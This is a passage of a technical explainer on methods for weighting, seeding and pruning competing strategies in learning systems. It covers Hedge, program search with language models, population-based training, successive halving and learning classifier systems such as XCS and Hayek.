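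Past results are more useful the more the new task resembles the old one. Carrying the weights over unchanged simply continues the earlier run, so a strategy that trailed by 100 points still has to make up that gap. Program-search systems often carry over the strategies themselves. *TurboEvolve* (2026), for example, automatically collects a pool of starting programs from separate earlier runs and gives every variant in a comparison the same pool, so that none starts with an advantage.

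A designer's guess is the most efficient method when it is right, but overconfidence in it risks much more than it gains. Raising the favorite's weight from 90% to 99.9% saves one point if the guess is correct and adds 46 if it is wrong. Leaving a tenth of the weight for the other strategies to share therefore gives up little and protects against a wrong guess.

The same trade-off appears when the strategies are points in a continuous space. Van der Hoeven shows that in convex problems, gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, is equivalent to exponential weighting with bell-shaped starting weights centered on the starting point. The extra loss from a bad start then grows with the square of the distance to the best point, so starting twice as far away quadruples the extra loss.

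### Strategies that arrive late

A strategy that joins partway through has no record, so the system needs a rule for scoring the rounds it missed. One sound method is to give the new strategy a share ε and multiply every existing weight by 1 − ε. The new strategy then has the weight it would hold if it had started with weight ε and performed exactly as well as the population as a whole until it joined.

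From that round on, the system runs Hedge with new initial weights. Its regret against the newcomer over the remaining R rounds is at most ln(1/ε)/η + η·R/8. Each older strategy is set back by ln(1/(1 − ε))/η, which is about one point when ε and η are both 0.1. If each newcomer always receives a share of 1/k, where k is the number of strategies including it, growth from 10 strategies to 100 sets each of the original ones back by a total of 23 points when η is 0.1. Their total starting handicap is then 46 points, the same as if all 100 had begun with equal weights.

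A program that stores weights before rescaling them can give new strategies the wrong starting weight. Suppose it starts every strategy at 1, including those added later, and multiplies each weight by exp(η·s) every round, where η is the learning rate and s is the strategy's score. After 500 rounds with an average score of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the older strategies have stored weights of about e²⁵, so a newcomer has almost no influence. If the program uses losses instead of scores, the older weights will have shrunk to about e⁻²⁵, and the newcomer gets nearly all the influence before it has been tested.

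In breeding populations, a candidate can also gain unearned influence from its parent. An edited copy of an excellent program may score well even if the edit made it worse. *HarnessTTT* (2026) addresses this by comparing proposals only with others that started from the same parent. In its system, one language model writes the instructions and tools that a second, unchanging model uses to search for programs.

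*HarnessTTT* also measures each result as an improvement over the best program so far, divided by the remaining gap to a published reference score. If the reference score is 1.00, going from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half the gap, and so does going from 0.990 to 0.995. Without this adjustment, late improvements would have small advantages and gain weight slowly, even if they were as hard to find as early ones.

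### Which circles survive in a small network

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) study a case where the competing strategies can be identified and measured from the first training step. They trained small networks on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59. Such networks solve the task by arranging the numbers 0 to 58 around circles. There are 29 possible circles, each with its own frequency k, and on circle k the number t sits k·t/59 turns from 0.

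A newly initialized network contains faint versions of all 29 circles. Each has a *signal*, the squared strength of its frequency in the 128 numbers that represent each input. The signal serves as a weight here, though the signals don't sum to one. Training included strong weight decay, which continually pulls the network's parameters toward zero. By the end of training, three to five circles usually remained.

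To find out what decided which circles survived, Ding and colleagues took ten starting representations and retrained the network 50 times from each, varying the rest of the network and the training data. The correlation between a circle's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. They then changed one circle's initial signal directly. The circle nearly always survived when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely survived when it was far below. This intervention is the study's best evidence that the initial signal causally affects survival.

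A circle was also more likely to survive if its signal shrank less during the first few steps, when weight decay shrank every signal. A simple classifier given both the initial signal and its early change was right 83.8% of the time. That accuracy means little unless the data contained similar numbers of survivors and losers, because if three to five of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle will die is right 83% to 90% of the time.

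A starting weight of zero excludes a strategy under Hedge, but a network can apparently rebuild a strategy from its other parts. When Ding and colleagues gave two circles strong signals and set the rest almost to zero, training sometimes revived one of the faint ones. When they removed all but one circle at the start, the network still finished with four.

The equations they fitted to the signals allow for this. They first tried equations from ecology in which the signals of two circles are multiplied together, as in models of predators and prey. These matched the measured rates of change but became unstable when used to reconstruct whole trajectories. A linear system worked better:

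dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·xⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of circle i, αᵢⱼ is the effect of circle j on it, and bᵢ is a constant. Unlike a strategy under the replicator equation, a circle with no signal can still grow, through bᵢ or the influence of other circles. The fit remained good when most coefficients were forced to zero, and the rest included both positive and negative effects between circles. But the equations describe the first 1,000 steps of completed runs, which is easier than predicting a new run.

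Some of the surviving circles also depended on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained network, the network could no longer do the task. With two circles its error was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

### A winner that needs its rival

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a closer mixture of competition and cooperation between strategies. They trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, to label handwritten characters. Each example showed two labeled characters, then an unlabeled character of the same kind as one of them.

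The network can solve this by *in-context learning*, finding the matching character in the example and copying its label. It can also memorize which label goes with which kind of character, then pick that label from the two available. To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels. In-context learning then gives the swapped label, while memorization gives the one from training.

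In-context learning appeared first and dominated for a while. The memorizing strategy developed more slowly, coexisted with in-context learning from roughly 3 million to 20 million training examples, and then replaced it. Someone who stopped training early would have concluded that in-context learning had won.

But in-context learning had depended on the memorizing strategy to get started. Both strategies use nearly the same circuits in the second layer and compete over what the first layer does. A new network made very slow progress on data that only in-context learning could solve. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had ended its training using the memorizing strategy.

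Memorization's head start also mattered. A network was trained first on data that only memorization could solve, then on data that allowed either strategy. In-context learning still appeared for a time if the switch came early, but it never appeared if the switch came late, because the memorizing strategy was already fully formed.

Singh and colleagues' mathematical model has a loss of the form (L₁ + μ)·L₂ + α·C. L₁ and L₂ are the errors of the fast and slow strategies, C penalizes the network for developing both, and μ is a permanent handicap on the fast one. The fast strategy wins and stays if μ is zero, but the slow one eventually takes over if μ is positive. This suggested that in-context learning, the fast strategy, would last if it had no handicap, so they made the matching character in each example identical to the unlabeled one. In-context learning then persisted in the small network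 and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

### How far a seed program fixes the result

A program search usually starts from a *seed program*, which initially has all or much of the weight in the database. Any other program must come from a series of edits to the seed or from a new sample from the language model.

The most detailed measurements come from Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari's *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026). Their programs divide a mobile network's capacity among several services as signal conditions change. They tried five seeds and a search with no seed, with ten runs of 64 proposals each, using the same language model throughout. A program's fitness was its worst result on 16 simulated signal traces. They then tested the program each run returned on 200 new traces.

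| Seed program | Seed's fitness | Mean score on new traces after search | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Fixed thresholds | −0.048 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Short greedy rule | 0.204 | 0.608 | 0.081 |
| Program from direct prompting | 0.297 | 0.436 | 0.104 |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| Program from an earlier search | 0.678 | 0.712 | 0.007 |

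The best seeds led to the best results, but the search improved them little. Starting from the previously evolved program, it raised average fitness only from 0.678 to 0.681. The greedy rule started below the program from direct prompting but finished well above it. On the original traces, the greedy rule rose from 0.204 to 0.564, while the prompted program rose from 0.297 to 0.394. The greedy rule may have been easier to improve because it was shorter, at 40 lines rather than 134, but the two programs also differed in structure and in the information they contained.

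Part of the weakest seed's benefit probably also came from the information it contained. This fixed-threshold program included a formula relating signal quality to transmission speed, which the prompt did not provide. A poor program can therefore be a useful seed if it contains something the language model would otherwise have to discover.

A seed can also restrict which edits are possible. *RankEvolve* tested three versions of BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. All three behaved identically at the start, scoring 40.30, but they exposed different amounts of code to editing. After 200 steps, the version that allowed only changes of settings and ready-made components reached 42.87. One that also allowed new formulas within a fixed sequence of operations reached 43.31, and one that left almost everything open reached 44.35. On data not used in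 the search, the last two were nearly tied, at 51.33 and 51.20. Each version was run only once, so the small differences are uncertain. However, programs outside the permitted edits have zero weight, so a longer search will not find them.

Different seeds can still lead to similar ideas. *RankEvolve* also started a search from a ranking method based on word probabilities, and both searches found ways to reduce the influence of very common words and of repeated words. The resulting formulas were quite different, and each kept traces of its seed.

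*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that a search can fail when its seed program is too simple or too strong. In a task about reordering table data, the search stagnated when the seed did no column reordering, and the score never rose above 0.74 when every subpopulation was given the best known program. In a scheduling task, a simple greedy seed led to a better result than a stronger policy did. Prompts can have as large an effect as seeds. In a data-routing task, generic advice stopped producing gains after eight iterations, and a suggestion to share routes between destinations then led to a program that scored 48% higher.

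More search reduces the influence of the seed, though perhaps slowly. *HarnessTTT* ran the same method from an ordinary seed and a stronger one on one mathematical problem. The run from the ordinary seed passed the stronger seed's starting score by the third round, and after 15 rounds the gap between the runs had narrowed from 0.013 to 0.007. There was only one run from each seed, so chance could account for some of the remaining gap.

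Dividing the search budget among several starts is one way to handle this uncertainty. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search methods on five tasks, varying the number of separate starts and the number of iterations per start. The best balance between starts and iterations depended on the method, the task and the total budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty.

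## When to remove a weak strategy

Removing a weak strategy saves the trials, memory and computing time it would otherwise use. The risk is that the strategy was only unlucky or slow to improve. Removal rules differ mainly in how much evidence they require and whether they leave a way to undo a mistake.

### Weight thresholds and late bloomers

The simplest rule removes any strategy whose weight drops below a fixed threshold. Suppose a strategy starts with a weight of 0.001 under Hedge, with a learning rate of 0.1, and scores 0.2 less than the rest of the population in each early round. Every round then multiplies its weight by about exp(−0.02). The weight falls below a threshold of 0.0005 after ln 2/0.02 rounds, or about 35, when the strategy is only seven points behind.

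This strategy could trail for 50 rounds and then outscore the leader by 0.2 points in every later round. Without the threshold, it would overtake a leader with 0.9 of the weight at about round 440. In a run of 1,000 rounds, it would finish 180 points ahead.

A weight threshold can also remove a strategy because of a low starting weight rather than poor results. With the same deficit, a strategy that started at 0.1 would last about 270 rounds. If 2,000 strategies start with equal weights, each starts at the threshold. Comparing scores instead of weights avoids this problem, but a fixed cutoff in points still doesn't account for how noisy the scores are.

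### Removal by confidence bound

A more careful rule removes a strategy only when chance is an unlikely explanation for its low average. Oded Maron and Andrew Moore introduced a method of this kind in the 1990s under the name Hoeffding races, and the bandit literature has a close relative called successive elimination. Both repeat the same steps:

1. Try every remaining strategy once and update its average score.
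2. Put an interval around each average that very probably contains the strategy's true average.
3. Find the interval with the highest lower end.
4. Remove every strategy whose whole interval lies below that point.
5. Continue until one strategy remains or the budget runs out.

If every interval contains its strategy's true average, this procedure cannot remove the best strategy. The top of the best strategy's interval is at least as high as its true average, which is at least as high as any rival's true average, which is at least as high as the bottom of that rival's interval.

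Hoeffding's inequality gives the width of the intervals. For n independent trials with scores between 0 and 1, the observed average is within ε of the true one with 95% confidence if

ε = √(ln 40/(2n)) ≈ 1.36/√n

If two strategies have true win rates of 0.50 and 0.55, and the observed rates match them, the intervals separate when ε falls to 0.025, which takes about 2,950 trials of each strategy. With win rates of 0.50 and 0.80, it takes about 82 trials of each. A race therefore drops bad strategies quickly and uses most of its trials on strategies that are nearly tied, where a wrong choice does the least harm.

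The 2,950 trials give each interval 95% confidence separately. For 95% confidence that all the intervals hold at once, a population of 16 strategies needs about 5,170 trials per strategy if the system checks only once, at the end. If it checks after every trial, one standard correction raises this to about 21,100. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, however. An ordinary 95% test of the difference between the two averages would need only about 765 trials per strategy, but it relies on a normal approximation and does not correct for repeated checks.

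Confidence bounds don't protect strategies that improve late, because they assume that a strategy's true average stays the same. A neural network improves as it trains, so even a narrow interval around its early average is weak evidence of its later scores. A race can therefore remove, with high confidence, a network that would have done well later.

### Successive halving

Successive halving fixes the budget in advance. It tests all the strategies briefly, removes the lower-scoring half, doubles the number of trials for each remaining strategy, and repeats. The table below shows the stages for 16 strategies and 640 trials. The last column gives the chance that a strategy with a win rate of 0.55 scores below one with a win rate of 0.50 in that stage.

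| Strategies | Trials each | Total trials | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 41% |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 38% |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 33% |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 26% |

These chances come from a normal approximation. Over n trials, the difference between the two observed win rates has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of

√((0.55·0.45 + 0.50·0.50)/n) ≈ 0.705/√n

With 10 trials, the standard deviation of the observed difference is 0.223, more than four times the true difference. Under a normal approximation, the better strategy scores lower than the weaker one 41% of the time, so the first cut is only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

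Suppose one of the 16 strategies wins 55% of its trials and the other 15 win 50%. By the same approximation, the first cut removes the best strategy about 38% of the time. If each stage counts only its own trials, successive halving picks the best strategy about 21% of the time, compared with about 17% for an equal split of 40 trials each and 6% for a random choice. This is a modest improvement when the strategies are this close. Successive halving works much better when many strategies are plainly bad, because after 10 trials each, a strategy that wins 80% of the time ranks below one that wins 50% in only about 7% of cases.

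### Hyperband and ASHA

A designer using successive halving must choose between testing many strategies briefly and testing a few for longer. Hyperband hedges by running successive halving several times, each with a different balance between the two. One run could follow the schedule above. Another could use the same 640 trials to give 8 strategies 40 trials each and the best 4 another 80 each, and a third could give 8 strategies 80 trials each without cutting any. The later runs can still find a good strategy if brief tests are misleading, but much of the extra testing is wasted if brief tests are reliable.

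Whenever a machine is free, the asynchronous successive halving algorithm (ASHA) promotes a strategy that ranks in the top fraction of those that have finished the stage so far, without waiting for the rest. Some early promotions therefore rest on very few comparisons. However, a strategy that misses promotion is only paused, and can still move up if enough weaker ones finish the stage later.

These methods are popular for tuning the settings of neural networks, where a strategy is a combination of settings and a trial is a stretch of training. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) cites earlier work in which ASHA outperformed successive halving, Hyperband and BOHB. BOHB is a version of Hyperband that uses past results to choose new settings, whereas ASHA chooses them at random.

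Short trials can still lead to poor choices with these methods. Chebykin and colleagues tested a related tool, SMAC3, on eight tasks in image classification and reinforcement learning, with compute equal to eight full training runs. On average it did no better than random search. They think this was because it used much of the compute on short runs and completed few long ones. Relying on short runs worked well for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but not for Humanoid, a simulated human body.

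### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) replaces the parameters and settings of the worst fifth of the networks with those of the best fifth, then perturbs the copied settings. Each copy continues training from the better network's current state, so it doesn't have to repeat the training that produced that state. Because the networks train in parallel, the search takes about as long as a single training run.

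PBT finds a schedule of settings instead of one fixed combination because it changes the settings during training. Jaderberg and colleagues show the advantage with a problem where the score is 1.2 − (a² + b²) and both a and b start at 0.9. One setting lets training shrink only a, and another lets it shrink only b. A network that keeps either setting throughout cannot score above 0.39, but one that switches between them partway can approach 1.2.

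PBT's weakness is that it judges each network by its current score, which makes the process "inherently greedy", as Jaderberg and colleagues put it. For example, lowering a network's learning rate, which controls the size of its training steps, usually improves the score at once, but keeping the rate high for longer often produces a better network in the end.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the damage on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. They ran PBT with 50 networks, and at each selection the bottom quarter copied the top quarter. PBT lowered the learning rate almost from the start. New networks trained from scratch with PBT's schedules reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule that kept the rate high for the first 30 passes through the data. The poor results on retraining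 show that the schedules themselves were at fault and that PBT had not just been unlucky with its networks.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in simulated robots. It compared PBT with a random search in which 32 agents trained with different settings and never copied one another. The table gives typical rewards over seven repetitions, with the paper's own method, MF-PBT, in the last column.

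| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | MF-PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

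After 50 million steps, population-based training (PBT) was ahead on three tasks, but after a billion steps random search was ahead on four. On Walker2D, PBT gained almost nothing after the first 50 million steps. In one Humanoid run, PBT's reward stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute such failures to easy but limited solutions, such as running on one leg, which an agent can't abandon without a large temporary loss of reward.

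PBT can fall behind independent training even without greedy changes of settings. When Doulazmi and colleagues kept all the settings fixed, so that PBT only copied parameters, it still did worse on some tasks. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, it did better, because copying spread the progress of lucky agents.

### Giving slow gains time to appear

One remedy is to select networks by how fast they improve instead of by their current score. Dalibard and Jaderberg's method, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups, only one of which uses the current score as its fitness. To judge a network in another group, the method copies it and briefly trains the copy with the settings of the next group in line. It then compares the resulting learning curves from points where the scores were about equal, and gives the faster-improving network the higher fitness. FIRE PBT raised the accuracy of the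 retrained ImageNet networks to 76.5%, almost the same as with the hand-tuned schedule.

The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish better. Doulazmi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption and prefer to let some agents train longer before judging them. MF-PBT has four groups of eight agents, with selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If an agent in a slow group outperforms one in a fast group, the fast group can copy both its parameters and its settings. A slow group copies only the parameters from a fast group, so that short-sighted settings do not spread. MF-PBT had the highest reward in all five rows of the table.

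Selecting less often in a single population also helps, but the best interval varies. Of the intervals Doulazmi and colleagues tried, 50 million steps worked best for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. In an earlier comparison, *To be greedy, or not to be* (2025), Chebykin's group found that no version of PBT was consistently best and that the interval strongly affected the results.

Chebykin and colleagues then developed a method that starts with an interval of 1% of the budget. When progress stalls, it restarts the population and doubles the interval. At each restart, half the networks keep a shrunken, noisy copy of earlier parameters and half get new random ones. With eight networks and eight repetitions per task, this method scored higher on average than ASHA, random search and every older version of PBT with an untuned interval. Keeping the interval constant hurt performance more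 than any other change they tried. One older version scored slightly higher when its interval was tuned for each task, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the tuning required four times the computation.

In the same tests, FIRE PBT did worst of the PBT versions, probably because a population of eight was too small to divide into groups. This is consistent with its earlier success on ImageNet, where the smallest version of FIRE PBT used 22 networks. It means that protecting slow strategies takes a larger population.

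A system can also replace a strategy only when it is far behind. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies population-based training to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where small validation sets make the scores noisy. Its replacement rule applies only to the bottom quarter of the population. A model in that group keeps its parameters if it is close to the best one, gets altered settings if it is moderately behind, and copies a stronger model only if the gap exceeds a larger limit. The method compares models at equal computing time, so that a model does not look better just because it has trained for longer.

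On a set of logic puzzles, Xu and colleagues compared eight models trained this way with eight trained independently. The table gives average accuracy near the end of training for both well-tuned and poor initial settings.

| Method | Well-tuned settings | Poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Replacement without changing settings | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Replacement with changing settings | 77.6% | 76.4% |

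With good settings, the main benefit was that fewer models did badly. The best model reached 78.1%, against 78.0% for the best independently trained model, so a designer who needed only one model would have gained almost nothing. With poor settings the benefit was very large, and most of it came from replacement alone. In the well-tuned run the learning rate rose before it fell, whereas on ImageNet it dropped early. The main comparisons are with independent training, not with ordinary PBT, so they don't measure how much the stricter replacement rule contributed.

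### The fixed-share rule

A system can also limit the influence of weak strategies without removing any. The *fixed-share rule* adds one step to Hedge. After each update, it takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all N strategies:

wᵢ′ = (1 − α)·vᵢ + α/N

Here vᵢ is the weight after the Hedge update. No weight can fall below α/N, so every strategy can recover in a limited time.

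Suppose two strategies start with equal weights and the learning rate is 0.1. The first scores 0.2 more per round for 1,000 rounds, then the second scores 0.2 more per round for another 1,000. Under ordinary Hedge, the second strategy has to make up its entire deficit, so its weight matches the first's only at the end. The learner finishes about 200 points short of one that switched strategies when the better strategy changed. Under the fixed-share rule with α = 0.001, the second strategy's weight settles at about 0.024 while it trails. Its weight matches the first's about 150 rounds after the change, and the learner finishes about 46 points short.

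The drawback of this protection is that inferior strategies always keep some weight. In the example, this loses the learner about 0.005 points per round once the weights have settled, or 5 points per 1,000 rounds. The loss increases with α, and it brings no benefit if conditions never change.

The guarantee follows from treating every possible sequence of strategies as a strategy in its own right. A sequence starts with a weight of at least 1/N, multiplied by α/N for each switch and by 1 − α for each round without one. The Hedge bound then limits the regret against any sequence with k switches over T rounds to

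[ln N + k·ln(N/α) + (T − k − 1)·ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηT/8

Each switch adds about ln(N/α)/η to the bound, or 76 points in the example.

### Soft down-weighting

Soft down-weighting reduces a weak strategy's influence without a fixed floor. *CompEvo* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system of ten language-model agents that forecast quantities such as electricity demand, each with its own way of selecting news. The combined forecast is a weighted average, and each agent's weight depends on a moving average of its rewards in which recent rewards count most. Old failures therefore count less over time, whereas Hedge always counts them in full.

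The system also has a pruning penalty, which is meant to suppress persistently weak agents without eliminating them. On the electricity data, removing this penalty raised the typical forecast error from 354 to 405, and giving all agents equal weight raised it to 452. The penalty helped on the other three datasets too. These tests support unequal weights, but they don't include a version that removes weak agents outright, so they can't show that down-weighting is better than removal.

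The penalty may also not work as intended. Each agent has an adjustable number called a gate, and the agent's weight is proportional to exp(gate × average reward/temperature), where the temperature is a constant. The penalty pushes the gates toward zero. But the rewards are negative forecast errors, so moving a positive gate toward zero increases the exponential. With a temperature of 1 and an average reward of −2, lowering the gate from 1 to 0.5 raises the exponential from 0.14 to 0.37. If the formula is taken literally, the penalty pushes the weights toward equality, and the improvement may have another cause.

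Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, apply a similar idea inside a single network, letting the influence of each neuron grow or fade during training. Their network recognized handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 95.5% when they removed 35% of its neurons after training, and to about 88% when they removed half. Many of the removed neurons must still have been useful, so the gradual fading had not determined how many neurons could be removed without reducing accuracy.

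### When removal is worth the risk

Removing weak strategies makes the most sense when trials take a lot of resources. If every strategy can be scored with almost no effort, as with published stock prices, there is little reason to delete any, because Hedge already makes the influence of the bad ones negligible. But when the strategies are ways of training a neural network, each trial can take days. One ImageNet run took Dalibard and Jaderberg about four days on one core of a specialized AI chip, and a population of 50 took about 200 core-days. Stopping hopeless runs halfway would save a lot of computing time.

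The number of candidates also matters. With 16 strategies and 640 trials, an equal split gives each strategy 40 trials, while successive halving gives the two finalists 150 each. With 1,024 strategies and 102,400 trials, an equal split gives each strategy 100 trials, while successive halving gives each finalist 10,230. The confidence bound needs 2,950 trials per strategy to separate win rates of 0.50 and 0.55. In the larger case, the equal split provides too few, but successive halving provides enough if the better strategy survives the first few cuts.

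Removal also requires conditions stable enough for early scores to predict later ones. Where the best strategy may change, it is safer to give every strategy a minimum weight than to remove any. If the strategies are still learning, the designer should delay the first cut until their ranking has mostly stopped changing. The designer can find that point by doing a few full-length runs without removal.

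A system that stops testing a strategy can still keep it and try it again if conditions change, because storing a program or a set of parameters usually takes far fewer resources than testing it. Xu and colleagues similarly let weak models copy from up to ten saved earlier versions as well as from the current best.

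## Strategies that pay for the right to act

The methods described so far score each strategy separately. This is difficult when several strategies act in turn and the reward arrives only at the end. In a maze, one strategy may pick the right corridor at the start and another may take the last step to the food. If only the last strategy gets the reward, the first gets no credit and the system may discard it. If all of them get an equal share, a strategy that led in a circle gets as much as the one that picked the corridor. Researchers call the problem of dividing the reward correctly the *credit assignment problem*.

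In one family of solutions, strategies buy the right to act. Each strategy has an account, and the balance takes the place of a weight. A strategy pays from its account when it acts, and earns from the reward or from whichever strategy acts next.

### The bucket brigade

Holland designed the *bucket brigade* for the if-then rules of his classifier systems. A rule's condition is a string of 0s, 1s and wildcards, and its strength serves as its wealth. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes a repeating cycle:

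1. Every rule whose condition matches the current messages makes a bid of c × specificity × strength. Here c is a constant such as 1/8, and specificity is the number of symbols in the condition that are not wildcards.
2. The highest bidders act, post messages of their own, and lose the amount they bid.
3. Each winner's bid goes in equal parts to the rules whose messages satisfied its condition.
4. If the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

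Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order and C's action earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of zero and bids a tenth of its current strength.

| Runs completed | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 3 | 1 | 28 | 271 |
| 10 | 70 | 264 | 651 |
| 50 | 888 | 966 | 995 |

The reward moves back one rule per run. Each rule's strength eventually settles at 1,000, where its bid and income are both 100.

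Holland estimates that a rule n steps before the reward needs about n runs before any of the reward reaches it. Building up substantial strength takes much longer. In this example, A takes 27 runs to exceed half its final strength, and a rule ten places from the end would need about 97. Holland's solution is a general rule that stays active throughout a long activity, such as going home. Because this rule is active both just after the opening rule acts and when the reward comes, it can pass strength to the opening rule on the next run.

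The payments also drive out some free riders. Suppose a rule posts the message C needs but does not bring about the situation in which C can act. The rule pays its bid, but C usually does not act next, so the rule gradually loses its strength. Holland does not address the harder case, in which the useful rule and the free rider are active together.

He also expected bidding to produce *default hierarchies*, in which a general rule handles most cases and more specific rules outbid it where it is wrong. The specific rules also help the general rule, which no longer pays for those mistakes. Wilson tested this in a simplified classifier system in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*. Bid competition neither improved performance nor encouraged default hierarchies, and he concluded that specificity should not affect the amount a rule pays.

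The bid formula may explain this. A rule's strength stops changing when its bid equals its average income, so of two rules with the same average income, the one that is twice as specific ends up with half the strength and makes the same bid. Once strengths settle, specific rules lose the advantage Holland meant to give them.

### Strong overgeneral rules

A rule can make regular mistakes even when its bid matches its average income. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, traces the poor performance of strength-based systems to *strong overgeneral* rules. Such a rule applies too widely, and in some situations it is wrong but stronger than the correct rule.

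Take two equally common situations, X and Y, with these rewards:

| Action | Reward in X | Reward in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,000 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 200 |

The correct rules are "in X, go left" and "in Y, go right". A third rule always goes left. If the system credits the full reward to every rule that backed the chosen action, the third rule averages 500, while "in Y, go right" averages 200. In X the third rule does no harm, because it agrees with the correct rule. In Y it outbids the correct rule and earns nothing, but the high rewards from X keep it strong. The system therefore averages 500 per round instead of the 600 it could average with the correct rules.

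Breeding makes this worse. If stronger rules have more offspring and weaker ones are more likely to be deleted, the system may lose the correct rule, "in Y, go right", altogether.

If the system pays only the winning rule, the problem can correct itself. The specialist for X outbids the general rule in X, so the general rule receives only the zero payoffs from Y. At a bid fraction of 0.1, its bid drops below 200 after nine losses. But this works only if a specialist for X already exists.

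The size of the rewards matters as much as the rule's error rate. If the correct action in Y earned a reward of 600 instead of 200, the general rule's average of 500 would no longer win there. A designer can sometimes even out the rewards in a one-step task, but Kovacs points out that this imbalance is built into non-trivial sequential tasks, where some situations are worth much more than others.

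Discounting is one source of such differences. Bull's *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) describes how Stewart Wilson's ZCS, a simplified classifier system, multiplies the amount it passes back to earlier rules by a discount rate below one. At a rate of 0.7, a correct action five steps before a reward of 1,000 is worth only 168. A rule that is correct near the goal but wrong far from it can therefore be very strong.

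### Paying for accuracy instead of reward

In Wilson's XCS, introduced in 1995, each rule predicts a reward, and its fitness for reproduction depends on the accuracy of that prediction rather than the size of the reward. Bull sees this as a partial return to Holland's first classifier system, which sharply cut the fitness of rules that predicted too large a reward.

*Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) gives a common form of the accuracy formula. With ε as a rule's average prediction error and ε₀ as the error the designer tolerates,

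accuracy = 1 if ε ≤ ε₀, and 0.1 · (ε/ε₀)^(−ν) otherwise

The exponent ν controls how quickly accuracy falls. XCS divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of all the rules that backed the same action on that occasion, then moves the rule's fitness toward the result.

In the example, the rule that always goes left predicts 500 and is off by 500 every time. With ε₀ = 10 and ν = 5, its accuracy is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while both correct rules have an accuracy of 1.

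The bad rule can still influence which action XCS chooses, even when its fitness is low. XCS values each action by taking a fitness-weighted average of the predictions from the matching rules for that action. If the overgeneral rule is the only one for going left in Y, XCS values that action at 500, however low the rule's fitness. To correct this, XCS needs a rule that accurately predicts a reward of zero for going left in Y. It therefore has to keep accurate rules about bad actions as well as good ones, which takes a larger population.

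XCS deletes rules when new ones push the population over its maximum size. In the usual version, a rule's chance of deletion is proportional to the typical number of rules that back an action alongside it, which stops the rules for one situation from crowding out the rest. If a rule's fitness is far below average, XCS also multiplies that chance by the average fitness divided by the rule's own. It does this only after the rule has had enough trials, so new rules are not penalized before they are tested. XCS can also discard a new rule if an experienced, accurate rule already covers every case it would handle.

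Kovacs shows that even with this remedy, overgeneral rules can have high fitness in XCS when rewards are noisier in some situations than in others. Suppose going right always gives a reward of 400. Going left gives exactly 200 in situation P, but either 0 or 1,000 with equal chance in situation Q. Left is the better choice in Q, where its average reward is 500. The rule "in Q, go left" correctly predicts this average but has an average error of 500. A broader rule, "in P or Q, go left", predicts 350 and has a lower average error of 325.

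With ν = 5, the system rates the broader rule as 8.6 times as accurate. If it weights the two predictions by accuracy, its estimate for going left in Q is about 366, so it goes right, which is the wrong choice. Noise can also matter in practice. Bull cites work in which ZCS, which rewards strength, outperformed XCS in some kinds of noisy task.

### The Hayek machine

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame the failures of classifier systems on weak property rights. Several rules can be active when a reward arrives, and all of them share it. A rule can therefore gain reward by being active at the right moment, even if its action makes the result worse. They note that classifier systems rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules.

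Hayek is a system of small programs called agents, each with some wealth. One agent at a time owns the right to act on the world, and the system sells that right in a series of auctions. Each agent simulates its actions, estimates the value of the resulting state, and bids that estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and acts. It then collects any reward, along with the price the next winner pays.

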